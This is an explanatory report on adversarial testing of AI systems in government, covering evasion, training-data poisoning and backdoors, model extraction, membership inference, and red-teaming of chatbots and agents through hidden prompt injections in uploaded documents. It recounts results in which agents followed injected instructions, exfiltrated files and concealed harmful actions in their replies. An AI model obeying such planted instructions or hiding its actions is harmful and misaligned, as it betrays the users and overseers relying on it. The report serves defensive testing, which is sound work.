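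An attacker with black-box access has to estimate the gradient. If the model returns a score, the attacker can raise one feature slightly, see how the score changes, and repeat this for every other feature. For the 40,000-pixel scan, a single step takes about 40,000 queries. Attackers therefore use estimates that need fewer queries, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. A test report should give the number of queries, because the benefits office can limit how many letters one applicant uploads.

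Forecasting models have no label to flip, so a tester needs to measure how far an attack shifts the forecast. Suppose a utility predicts winter demand from three weather stations, and the forecast falls by 40 megawatts for each degree that a station's reading rises. An attacker who can raise all three readings by one degree lowers the forecast by 120 megawatts. The tester would plot this error against ε and mark the point where it exceeds the utility's reserve. Temperature, wind speed and past demand have different units, so each needs its own limit. The limits should also exclude false readings that would probably be noticed, such as a station reporting ten degrees more than its neighbours.

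### Poisoning

To poison a classifier, an attacker needs access to its training data or to the sources developers collect it from. To test whether a backdoor would work, the benefits office could train its classifier twice, once on clean data and once on a copy in which 100 of the 10,000 letters are forgeries with a small mark in the corner and the label "genuine". The tester then measures each version's accuracy on ordinary letters and the share of marked forgeries it accepts. If the backdoor works well, accuracy barely changes and the backdoored version accepts close to 100% of the marked forgeries. Repeating the experiment with 10, 50 and 200 planted letters shows how much access to the training data an attacker would need.

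Other attackers poison training data only to make the model worse. Testers measure this damage by the drop in ordinary accuracy, which they can often detect with a clean set of examples kept out of training.

The backdoor experiment shows how easily someone could poison the office's training process, but not whether someone already has. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study for the US Air Force, testing against every possible trigger is intractable. Attackers can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels, so checking the labels would not reveal it. The study suggests making such attacks harder and using monitors to detect when a deployed model's performance falls. Testers can then simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor raises an alarm. One clean result is not enough, since an attacker may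 get another chance each time the developers retrain the model on data from the field.

### Extraction and inference

Extraction requires only the ability to query the model. The attacker submits inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. If the three-feature linear classifier returns exact scores, four queries are enough. Setting every feature to zero gives the constant, and setting each feature to one in turn gives its weight. A neural network takes far more queries, and the copy is usually approximate.

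The tester measures how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs, and how many queries were needed to make the copy. If they agree on 95% of letters after 5,000 queries, the office should find out whether anyone could send that many without being noticed. The copy may be valuable in itself, and a fraudster can also practise white-box attacks on it, as he could on a downloadable model.

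In the simplest inference attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to discover whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. The tester submits 500 letters from the training set and 500 similar letters from outside it, then guesses that those with high scores came from the training set. If this picks out 300 of the training letters and 200 of the others, the guesses are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

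That average can hide a serious leak. With a stricter threshold, the attack might pick out only ten letters, all from the training set, and the attacker could be nearly certain about those ten applicants. The tester should also report how many training records the attack finds when it makes almost no false guesses.

Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data. A tester can measure how closely the reconstructions match real records. In a study, the National Academies warn that these attacks can work even with limited access to the model. Their suggested defences include restricting queries and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that no single record has much influence on the result.

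Neither the Energy Department nor DARPA appears to have published a measured rate of poisoning, extraction or inference for any model in government use.

### Mjölnir, Photon and Lantern

The Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed is the most ordinary of the three tools. A utility uploads a model and selects adversarial tests to run on it. The department says the results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has compromised it. These categories seem to cover evasion and at least some privacy attacks, but the announcement does not name the attacks or give limits on the changes they make.

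Users can also compare models to see which is most robust "and by what margin". The answer may depend on ε. Suppose model A keeps 85% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 30% at ε = 0.05, while model B keeps 80% and 60%. Model A is better against very small changes and much worse against larger ones. Before looking at the ranking, a utility should therefore decide how far an attacker could plausibly shift its data.

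Uploading a model may give Mjölnir white-box access to it. The testbed would still need the training data to run a poisoning experiment or check the guesses in a membership test, but the announcement mentions only models. Without published scores, it's impossible to say how robust the models in American utilities are.

Photon and Lantern come from the Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The lab's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes work there on attacks against vision, language, biometric, autonomous and other systems.

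Photon automates the search for a good attack. Even PGD has several settings, including the step size and the number of steps, and poor choices can make a weak model look strong. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, the software starts with attacks from the published literature and refines the ones that work while looking for new weaknesses. It stops when the model's performance stops getting worse. Many attack programs run at once on the Frontier supercomputer and share their findings without a central manager. The laboratory built Photon from DeepHyper, which it had developed to find the best settings for large neural networks.

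Oak Ridge's published figures are about speed. Each hour, Photon can send 60,000 jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to unlock behaviour that a language model's developer has restricted. It kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time. Oak Ridge does not say what share of those prompts succeeded, and it gives no figures for classifiers. The stopping rule is also limited, since a model may have weaknesses that none of Photon's attacks can expose.

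With Lantern, a person works on one image at a time. Young and colleagues point out that academic researchers attack thousands of images to get statistically significant results, whereas a real attacker may care about only one. Their example is someone who wants to stop his photograph from matching another one of him in a database. He would try different settings, look at each result and keep the least visible change that works.

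A Lantern user selects a model, uploads an image, chooses an attack from ART and adjusts its settings. The user can also draw a mask to confine the changes to one area. Lantern displays the original image, the altered one and the difference between them. In one demonstration, the researchers altered only the bumper area in an image of a minivan to try to make a model classify it as a sports car. They describe the attack as successful but write that the model labelled the altered image a minivan, which is presumably a writing error.

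In a second demonstration, on a face recognition model, the changes became clearly noisy and suspicious when ε was above 0.1. The researchers made them subtler by adjusting the settings, including how the attack measured distance. The examples above limited the change to each feature separately, but other attacks limit the total of all the changes (the L1 distance) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). An ε of 0.1 in one test is therefore comparable with 0.1 in another only if both use the same distance and pixel scale.

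Young and colleagues publish no success rates for Lantern. Hand-tuning an attack on a single image cannot produce a meaningful success rate, but it can find a working attack on an image that a bulk test recorded as safe.

### Why fielded systems need other tests

An attacker who wants a drone to overlook a truck can paint the truck, cover it or put a decoy beside it, but usually can't edit the pixels in the drone's images. The camera records the truck from changing heights and angles, in whatever light there is. A 3% change to each pixel might not fool the model under these conditions, so a digital test can overstate the danger from this attacker.

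A curve for tiny changes to every pixel can also understate the danger, because a printed patch may change a small area completely. The consequences of an error also depend on the rest of the vehicle. One misread frame may do no harm if the software combines many frames before acting, while a series of slightly wrong distance readings could bring the vehicle to a halt.

DARPA's *SABER* says researchers have typically tested these attacks under "relatively pristine control", and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. It doesn't quantify the gap between laboratory and field results, so a tester can't simply adjust a laboratory score to allow for it.

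DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was mainly about defence. Its Armory testbed let researchers run a defence against known attacks, alter the scenario and check whether the results held. GARD also helped to develop ART. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that the agency had passed defensive technology from the programme to CDAO. *Armory-library* describes its software as the successor to GARD's testbed.

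Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) continues DARPA's work on adversarial attacks but concentrates on the attackers, aiming to build a model red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), improving defences is out of scope, though the red team will share feedback with the teams whose systems it attacks. The programme also excludes language models.

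SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". His 2025 presentation to prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points of attack. The last column of the table below shows roughly which of the four families each belongs to.

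| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, before training | Alters the scene so that sensors collect poisoned data | Poisoning |
| Sensors | Manipulates them directly | Poisoning or evasion, depending on when it happens |
| Link between sensors and stored data | Corrupts the feed | Usually poisoning |
| Database | Breaks in and alters the data | Poisoning |
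| Model | Alters it directly | Poisoning |
| Live data going to the model | Degrades it | Evasion, or simple disruption |
| Model's answers | Queries the model to learn about it or recreate its training data | Extraction or inference |
| Surroundings, during use | Adds an adversarial patch or the trigger for a backdoor | Evasion, or the use of an earlier backdoor |

The red team can combine physical objects, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which includes jamming or interfering with signals. Every attack has to make the AI itself fail, so breaking into a sensor to corrupt its images counts, but attacking the other side's command posts does not. The team also has to deal with several sensors at once, and a patch that fools a camera may not affect lidar, which measures distance with lasers. DARPA plans to vary the attackers' access from white-box to hidden-box and to experiment with how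 easy the attacks are to detect.

SABER measures what happens to the mission. In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian combines damage, time and cost in one measure of the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

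P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so that P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.5 and R is 1 / 0.5, or 2. A stronger attack that cuts the speed to 6 kilometres an hour raises R to 2.5. An attack that does no extra damage but lowers C from 0.6 to 0.2 also raises R to 2.5. A commander would therefore need to see P, T and C to understand an improvement in R.

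Bastian's slides confusingly give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack in the drone exercise. If P were that rate, a more successful attack would lower R, so the formula works only if P is the success rate under attack. SABER aims to raise R by 40% over the baseline by the fourth and last experiment in each exercise.

People will do much of this testing, at least at first. Each experiment lasts seven days or more, and participants need a secret-level security clearance. Bastian eventually wants a more automated process, in which a software agent receives information about a system's pipeline and recommends which attacks to use.

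The programme moved from planning to contracts in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the notice of a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a contract with Lockheed Martin worth up to $4,699,075, running from the same day to 31 January 2028. On 4 May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

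The 2025 schedule allowed four months for preparation and nine for the ground-vehicle exercise, with experiments at the end of the exercise's first, third, sixth and ninth months. If the schedule began on 1 February 2026, two of those experiments should have taken place by the end of August, and the drone exercise would begin in March 2027. DARPA does not appear to have confirmed these dates or published any results by early October 2026. It may never publish detailed results, since much of the work is classified and contractors need the agency's approval to publish.

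## Attack tests on language models and agents

A tester can make a small, uniform change to a scanned letter, such as making every pixel 3% brighter, but can't do the same to a sentence, because changing one word may reverse its meaning and a complete rewrite may preserve it. An attacker with access to a language model's parameters can still use gradients to search for wording that defeats it. A government office with only black-box access usually can't, so the quality of its tests depends mostly on how it generates its test inputs.

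### What the probes look for

The table gives an example of each main weakness, with the benefits office's chatbot as the target.

| Weakness | Example of a probe | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | A user wraps a request for a forged reference letter in a piece of fiction | The reply contains a letter someone could use |
| Disclosure of personal or system data | A user claims to be an applicant's sister and asks about his case | The reply contains details from his file |
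| Prompt injection | An uploaded payslip contains a hidden instruction | The chatbot carries out the instruction |
| Answers beyond the system's knowledge | A user asks about a rule that the rule book doesn't cover | The chatbot invents a rule |
| Misuse of tools | A user talks the chatbot into looking up a stranger's file | The log shows a request for that file |

A tester can check for disclosure by planting an invented word in the system prompt and another in each fictional case file, then searching every reply for them. The search finds copied text but misses paraphrases.

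One attack can exploit several weaknesses at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one example, a user manipulated an AI medical assistant over several messages until it made an unauthorised tool call and disclosed another patient's records. If the tester records this only as a data leak, engineers may add a filter for medical details instead of a permission check in the records tool.

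A system can give answers beyond its knowledge even when no one is attacking it. An honest applicant can ask about an unusual case, receive an invented rule and miss a deadline because of it. A test suite that contains only hostile messages would not detect this failure.

### Fixed libraries and automatic variation

The simplest source of probes is a fixed library, a stored list of probes, each with a description of acceptable behaviour. Every model receives the same list, so results are easy to compare, and repeating the test after a change takes little work.

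Libraries go out of date as attackers invent new methods and developers train models to resist the old ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer attacks, which adapt to the defence they face, can easily beat defences once reported to have a 0% attack success rate. Publishing a library may make it go out of date sooner, since a developer can train a model on the published probes and raise its score without making it much safer against other attacks. The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks from a competition but published only 95, which worked on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and on none of the closed commercial models. The full set is available only on request.

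A program can enlarge a library of probes by varying the existing ones. It can paraphrase or translate a message, add spelling mistakes, change who the user claims to be, or move a hidden line to another part of a document. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to medicine. Its scenarios cover more than 150 subjects in nine categories, including medical errors, privacy and bias. The researchers altered the prompts to expose failures and scored eleven language models on seven dimensions.

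Testers can quickly multiply their probes by varying them. If the benefits office has 40 payslip probes and produces each in every combination of five phrasings, four languages and three file formats, it has 2,400. The variants are useful because a model that resists an instruction in English may follow it in Tamil. However, the 2,400 probes use only 40 attack ideas, so a report that gives only the larger number exaggerates how much the office has tested.

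Writing new attack prompts for a specialist field requires knowledge of that field. In *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory describes a prototype it is developing that divides this work among several AI agents. One agent supplies scientific concepts and plausible threats, a second turns them into attack prompts, and a third checks whether a scientist would find the prompts believable. A quality-control agent removes duplicates and tries the prompts on several language models. A coordinating agent consults human experts about which weaknesses are realistic. The system returns a poor prompt to the appropriate agent with comments until it is good enough for the prompt library. Argonne's researchers separated the roles so that no single model has to act as scientist, attacker and examiner at the same time.

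### An attacker model that revises its attempts

An automated tester can also imitate a persistent person. An attacker model writes a probe, sees what happens and tries something else. For the hidden instruction in a payslip, the loop might work like this:

1. The tester states the goal, which is to change the account number in the payment records to one ending in 99. The tester also sets a budget of 100 queries.
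2. The attacker model writes the hidden text.
3. The harness resets the test copy of the chatbot, uploads the payslip and asks an ordinary question about eligibility. This uses one query.
4. The judge checks the payment records. If the number has changed, the loop stops, and the harness saves the payslip and tries it again on fresh copies to see how reliably it works.
5. If the number hasn't changed, the harness gives the attacker model the chatbot's reply and a score for how close the attempt came.
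6. The attacker model revises the hidden text, and the loop returns to step 3.
7. After 100 queries without success, the loop stops and the report records that this attacker failed within this budget.

The attacker model uses the score in step 5 to work out which attempts came closer to succeeding. An attempt that the chatbot ignored might get 0, one that made it mention the hidden line might get 3, and one that made it request the payment tool before a guardrail blocked the request might get 8. Without a score, the attacker model has to infer its progress from replies that may all look alike.

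Testers have to give the attacker model the same information that an attacker in the threat model would have. A real applicant sees the chatbot's replies but not its tool requests or a score calculated from them. A loop that gives the attacker model those requests or scores may find weaknesses faster, which is useful for engineers, but its success rate would overstate what an outsider could achieve with the same number of tries.

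The query budget should also reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. If the office lets each applicant upload ten documents a day, a fraudster with one account could make 100 attempts in ten days. With 40 scenarios and 100 queries for each, the target handles up to 4,000 conversations, and the attacker model and the judge each do a similar amount of work. An attacker model may keep refining an approach that will never work, so a tester can often get more from the same number of queries by starting again from a different idea after, say, 20 queries without progress.

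Attacker models also tend to produce similar attacks after one succeeds. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes research in which two automated tools attacked the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested both versions on three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, an attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other version.

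Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But they saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it to a tool finding one trick and reusing it on task after task. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

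The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. A government platform could at least report both the number of successful attacks and the number of different techniques they used. This would be especially useful for a tool as fast as Oak Ridge's Photon.

In the same study, ready-made injection attacks against PIPETTE-trained agents succeeded on average in less than half a percent of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what persistence adds. Still, an office that ran only the ready-made attacks would have had little reason to suspect the remaining weakness.

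### Singapore's local tests

Whichever method an office uses, its probes have to fit the people and rules it deals with. A library of probes in standard English may not show how a Singaporean chatbot handles Singlish, the local form of English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. Guardrails are affected too, because a filter can't block a Singlish insult that it fails to detect.

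*Lost in Localization* (2025) introduces RabakBench, a set of about 5,300 examples for this purpose, covering hateful content, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct. Commercial guardrails scored unevenly across these categories. Amazon's scored about 71 out of 100 on hateful content and 27 on self-harm, while Microsoft's scored about 30 on hateful content and 58 on self-harm. An office that chose a guardrail by its overall reputation could easily pick the weaker one for its own users.

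GovTech uses RabakBench in a broader set of tests. According to GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, the latest run took place in August 2026. The site's total is 79 models, and its leaderboard ranks 50 of them. The averages below are GovTech's, and the ranges come from the leaderboard.

| Test | What the model receives | Desired behaviour | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 harmful prompts from RabakBench, in four settings | Refuse, or redirect the user safely | 87% | 76% to 96% |
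| Knowledge robustness | 331 questions about government policy, with the answers removed from the source material | Admit that it doesn't know | 58% | 24% to 70% |
| Demographic fairness | 3,520 invented student profiles that differ only in the gender and ethnicity their names suggest | Write equivalent testimonials | 0.275 (lower is better) | 0.0003 to 0.9223 |

The refusal test covers four applications. A general assistant receives jailbreak prompts, a physics tutor receives questions about improvised weapons, a careers adviser receives requests for recruitment scams, and a writer of job descriptions receives criteria that violate Singapore's fair employment guidelines. The last set of prompts is hard to borrow from a foreign test library, because authors elsewhere may not know which criteria the guidelines forbid.

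For the knowledge test, GovTech uses a method called leave-one-out. For the benefits office, it would remove only the rule book's entry on rent arrears and then ask about rent arrears. The system prompt instructs the model to cite its source or say that it doesn't know. The model receives all the remaining material in half of the test conditions and only search results in the other half. For the search, a model first writes a hypothetical answer, which is used to find similar documents, so the results look relevant even though the real answer is missing. GovTech considers invented answers most likely when specific factual questions are combined with this kind of search.

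The method comes with a reusable software library called KnowOrNot. *Know Or Not* (2025) used it to build PolicyBench from Singaporean policy material. PolicyBench includes 135 questions on immigration, 112 on pensions and 29 on health insurance. The researchers chose subjects that differ in complexity and specialisation because they expected both to affect how much a model relies on information from its training. Another agency could build the same kind of test from its own rule book.

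If a model scores 58%, some of the other 42% of its answers may still be true, because the model may have learned the missing rule in training. Relying on such answers is still risky for a benefits office, since the rule may have changed after the training data was collected and the reply can't cite a current source.

The leaderboard also shows why a single ranking would mislead. The two models that refused the most harmful prompts, 96%, both scored 58% on knowledge. The model that refused the fewest, 76%, scored 69% on knowledge, one point below the best. Another refused 89% but scored only 24%. For a chatbot that answers questions about policy, the model with the lowest refusal rate might be the better choice if it were paired with a good guardrail.

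Newer models are not always better at refusing. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus refused 92% of the prompts and Qwen3.7 Plus refused 84%, so an office that upgraded without repeating the test could have unknowingly adopted a model that refuses less often. Smaller gaps are less meaningful. If GovTech sends all 50 prompts in each of the four settings, it collects 200 replies per model, and the four-point gap between its top third and bottom third is eight replies.

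A model that refused every request would score 100% on the refusal test, and one that answered every question with "I don't know" would presumably do very well on the knowledge test. An office using these tests to choose a model would therefore need to add harmless requests, as well as questions that the rule book does answer.

### What human testers add

An automated test can only check for harms that somebody has already described. The CDAO's pilot in military medicine relied on people who could recognise harms for themselves. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise. Participants tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and on giving medical advice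 as a chatbot. The volunteers invented their cases to keep real patients' data out of the test.

The clinicians recorded more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four each. A Defense Department spokesperson said that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's healthcare system, but gave few other details. The department did not name the models, so a military hospital can't use the results to choose between them. It also hasn't said how many attempts the participants made, which findings anyone could reproduce, or how many describe the same weakness. Without those details, readers can't calculate a failure rate.

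A clinician can see that a fluent summary is dangerous because it leaves out an allergy. An automated judge will probably miss the omission unless whoever wrote its instructions thought to mention allergies. A clinician can also judge whether a question resembles what a tired nurse would type at the end of a shift, which matters when testers want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use.

What counts as harmful also varies between countries. For a red-teaming challenge organised by IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, testers helped identify the three main bias concerns in each of nine countries. The organisers recommend consulting local people when setting the threshold for a harmful answer. They used software to group and analyse the English data, but people also reviewed the replies in English and the regional languages. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation concluded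 from a separate trial of generative AI assurance that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, The Straits Times reported.

People are slow and expensive, and two clinicians given the same chatbot will try different things, so it makes sense to have people find weaknesses and software retest them. The Pentagon planned something similar. In a release reproduced in OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, it promised benchmark datasets based on the exercise for evaluating future vendors and tools. CDAO was also writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Once a clinician's case is in a dataset, a program can vary the patient's age, sex or ethnicity and check whether the advice changes when it shouldn't.

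### How a document takes over an agent

Agents add another problem, because the harmful instruction can come from someone who never uses the system. For example, a caseworker might ask the office's agent to summarise a landlord's letter and arrange an inspection. The agent retrieves the letter through its document tool, and the software adds the text to the same input as the caseworker's request. The letter contains an instruction for the agent to send the tenant's file to an outside address. If the model treats this instruction as part of its task, it produces a request to the email tool, and the software sends the file with the caseworker's authority. The caseworker still receives a good summary and an inspection date, and may not notice that the file was sent.

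A hijacking test reproduces this with two tasks. The user task is the legitimate request, and the injection task is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The tester records whether the agent completed each one. Completing both is the most worrying result, because the caseworker has no reason to check what else the agent did. If the agent completes neither, it has resisted the attack but failed to do the legitimate work.

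A test that records only whether attacks succeed would give a good score to an agent that abandons its task. In the research on PIPETTE, a detection tool called PromptGuard discarded any document it flagged. Help Net Security reports that under one attack PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A benefits office that used this protection might block the landlord's attack but leave most of its post unread. AgentDojo, a collection of hijacking tests developed at ETH Zurich, measures both how well an agent completes its tasks and how well it resists attacks. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* provides these tests for use with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework.

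### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The institute used AgentDojo to test agents that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model had ranked among the best on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking. The agents worked in four simulated environments, for office work, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking, each with its own imitation tools.

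The staff first spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and connecting it to Inspect. They also added more serious injection tasks, such as getting the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed these injected instructions.

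The best-known result comes from attacks that the American staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute designed for one particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from the office environment, then measured them on tasks they had set aside, so that they could rule out attacks that worked only on the tasks used for development. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent is operating.

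If the testers had used only the older attacks, they would have concluded that the model was fairly safe. The new attacks changed that conclusion, and they required only enough time to study how this model behaved, not access to its parameters.

The researchers also compared five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a multi-stage theft in which the agent copied the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted them and sent a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. This average does not reflect how much the tasks differed in danger. The agent ran a malicious program fairly often, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing the files worked less often but would have caused far more damage than the harmless email.

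These rates describe a model that is now two years old, so they are not a sound basis for judging a current one, but the method is less dated. In 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 31 public hijacking attacks. The testers used four attacker tasks and placed the attacker's instruction in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each of the twelve combinations of task and location, they found the attack that worked best against the model on one set of scenarios, then measured how well it worked on another.

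The second set is necessary because the tester chooses the best of 31 attacks. If every attack has a true success rate of 20% and the tester tries each on 20 scenarios, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times by luck. The tester would then report a success rate of 40% or higher for an attack whose true rate is 20%.

### Comparing models

In 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models it tested. An office can use this ratio to choose between models that are otherwise equal, but it needs the underlying rates to judge whether either is safe enough, because 12 times 1% is a very different risk from 12 times 5%.

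The library of 2,679 attacks came from Gray Swan's competition, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped to design. CAISI contributed to the analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), including at least once against every model.

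In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as finance or healthcare. In 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. The participants controlled part of one document, message or web page. A successful attack usually had to make the agent perform a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing that action. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users rarely read the full log of an agent's actions.

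The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found that its reply concealed the action in about 53% of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant to an office that cares mainly about the harmful action, because an office that pays a fraudster loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

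Attack success rates also varied with the type of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer and 2.5% on agents that wrote software. Most models were more vulnerable when using tools than when operating a computer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use. Testing an agent in one kind of work is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in another.

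More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science examination and found only a weak relationship (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the examination, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The researchers suspect that how a developer trains its models matters more than the models' general ability.

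The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they saw the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, though an attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning for most models, while an office might leave it on. When they later tested one model, Kimi K2, both ways, previously successful attacks worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

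After the competition, the researchers tried each of the 2,679 saved attacks on every model that could run it. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten the Qwen model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An office that builds its library by attacking a weak model will therefore collect many attacks that are of little use for testing a strong one. It would do better to develop attacks on the most resistant model it can use and then try them on the rest. To compare vendors fairly, it would still need attacks developed on several models.

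A single attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers found five families of such near-identical attacks, and four of them each came entirely from one participant, so a few inventive people had a large effect on the results. This is a reason to keep repeating competitions even after automated attackers improve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, with scenarios including data theft, destruction of data and unintended payments.

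### Stormbreaker's two methods

A competition of this kind varies the model and the attack but keeps each scenario's instructions and tools much the same. An office can change its own system at any time, for example by giving an agent a new tool. In July 2026 the Energy Department released Stormbreaker, an extension of its Mjölnir testbed, to test the effects of such changes in power systems and the equipment that controls them. The department lists six things that can affect the result: the underlying model, its system instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the agent's environment.

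The first method, configuration transfer, changes one or more of the six components and holds the rest constant. GSA's comparison of a model under different system prompts is a simple version of this. With three options for each component, there are 729 possible configurations. Starting from one baseline and changing a single component at a time requires testing only 13 of them, and any difference from the baseline can be attributed to the component that changed.

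The shortcut fails when two changes are dangerous only in combination. Take an agent that helps a grid operator to sort alarms, and suppose a tester gets these results from 100 injection attempts on each configuration:

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 |
| New instructions that let the agent act without asking | 6 |
| New tool that can open a circuit breaker | 7 |
| Both changes | 31 |

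The two changes together produce 31 successes, compared with the roughly nine that the separate results suggest, because the agent now has both the means to do damage and permission to use them. Stormbreaker lets users change several components together, so a tester could begin with single changes and then, of the 15 pairs that six components make, try those that seem likely to interact.

In the second method, limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. For the alarm agent, the tester might feed in one false sensor reading, then two, four and eight, with 20 attempts at each level, and pass the agent at a level if it identifies the real fault at least 18 times. If the agent succeeds 19 times with four false readings but 11 times with eight, the tester tries six to narrow down the limit. Plotting the success rate against the number of false readings gives a curve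 similar to that of a classifier's accuracy against ε.

The tester has to choose the pass mark and the size of the steps before starting. Otherwise, the tester may mistake an unlucky run at an easy level for the agent's limit, or be tempted to repeat the level until the agent passes. The department also intends to use Stormbreaker to find out how well AI could help with defence or be used in an attack, so a harder scenario may measure a model's skill more than its resistance to manipulation. A limit applies only to the kind of difficulty that the tester increased. For example, an agent that copes with six false readings may still follow a single hidden instruction in a maintenance log.

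## How results are scored

An automated test of a chatbot or agent produces hundreds of transcripts, each with a verdict from the judge. Testers usually summarize these verdicts as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. This rate measures how often an attack works but not how much harm it does, so a finding also needs a severity rating.

All the figures for the benefits office in this section are invented. Suppose a tester hides instructions in 60 payslips and uploads each one five times. An attempt succeeds if the account number in the payment records changes. Twelve of the 300 attempts succeed, so the attack success rate is 4%.

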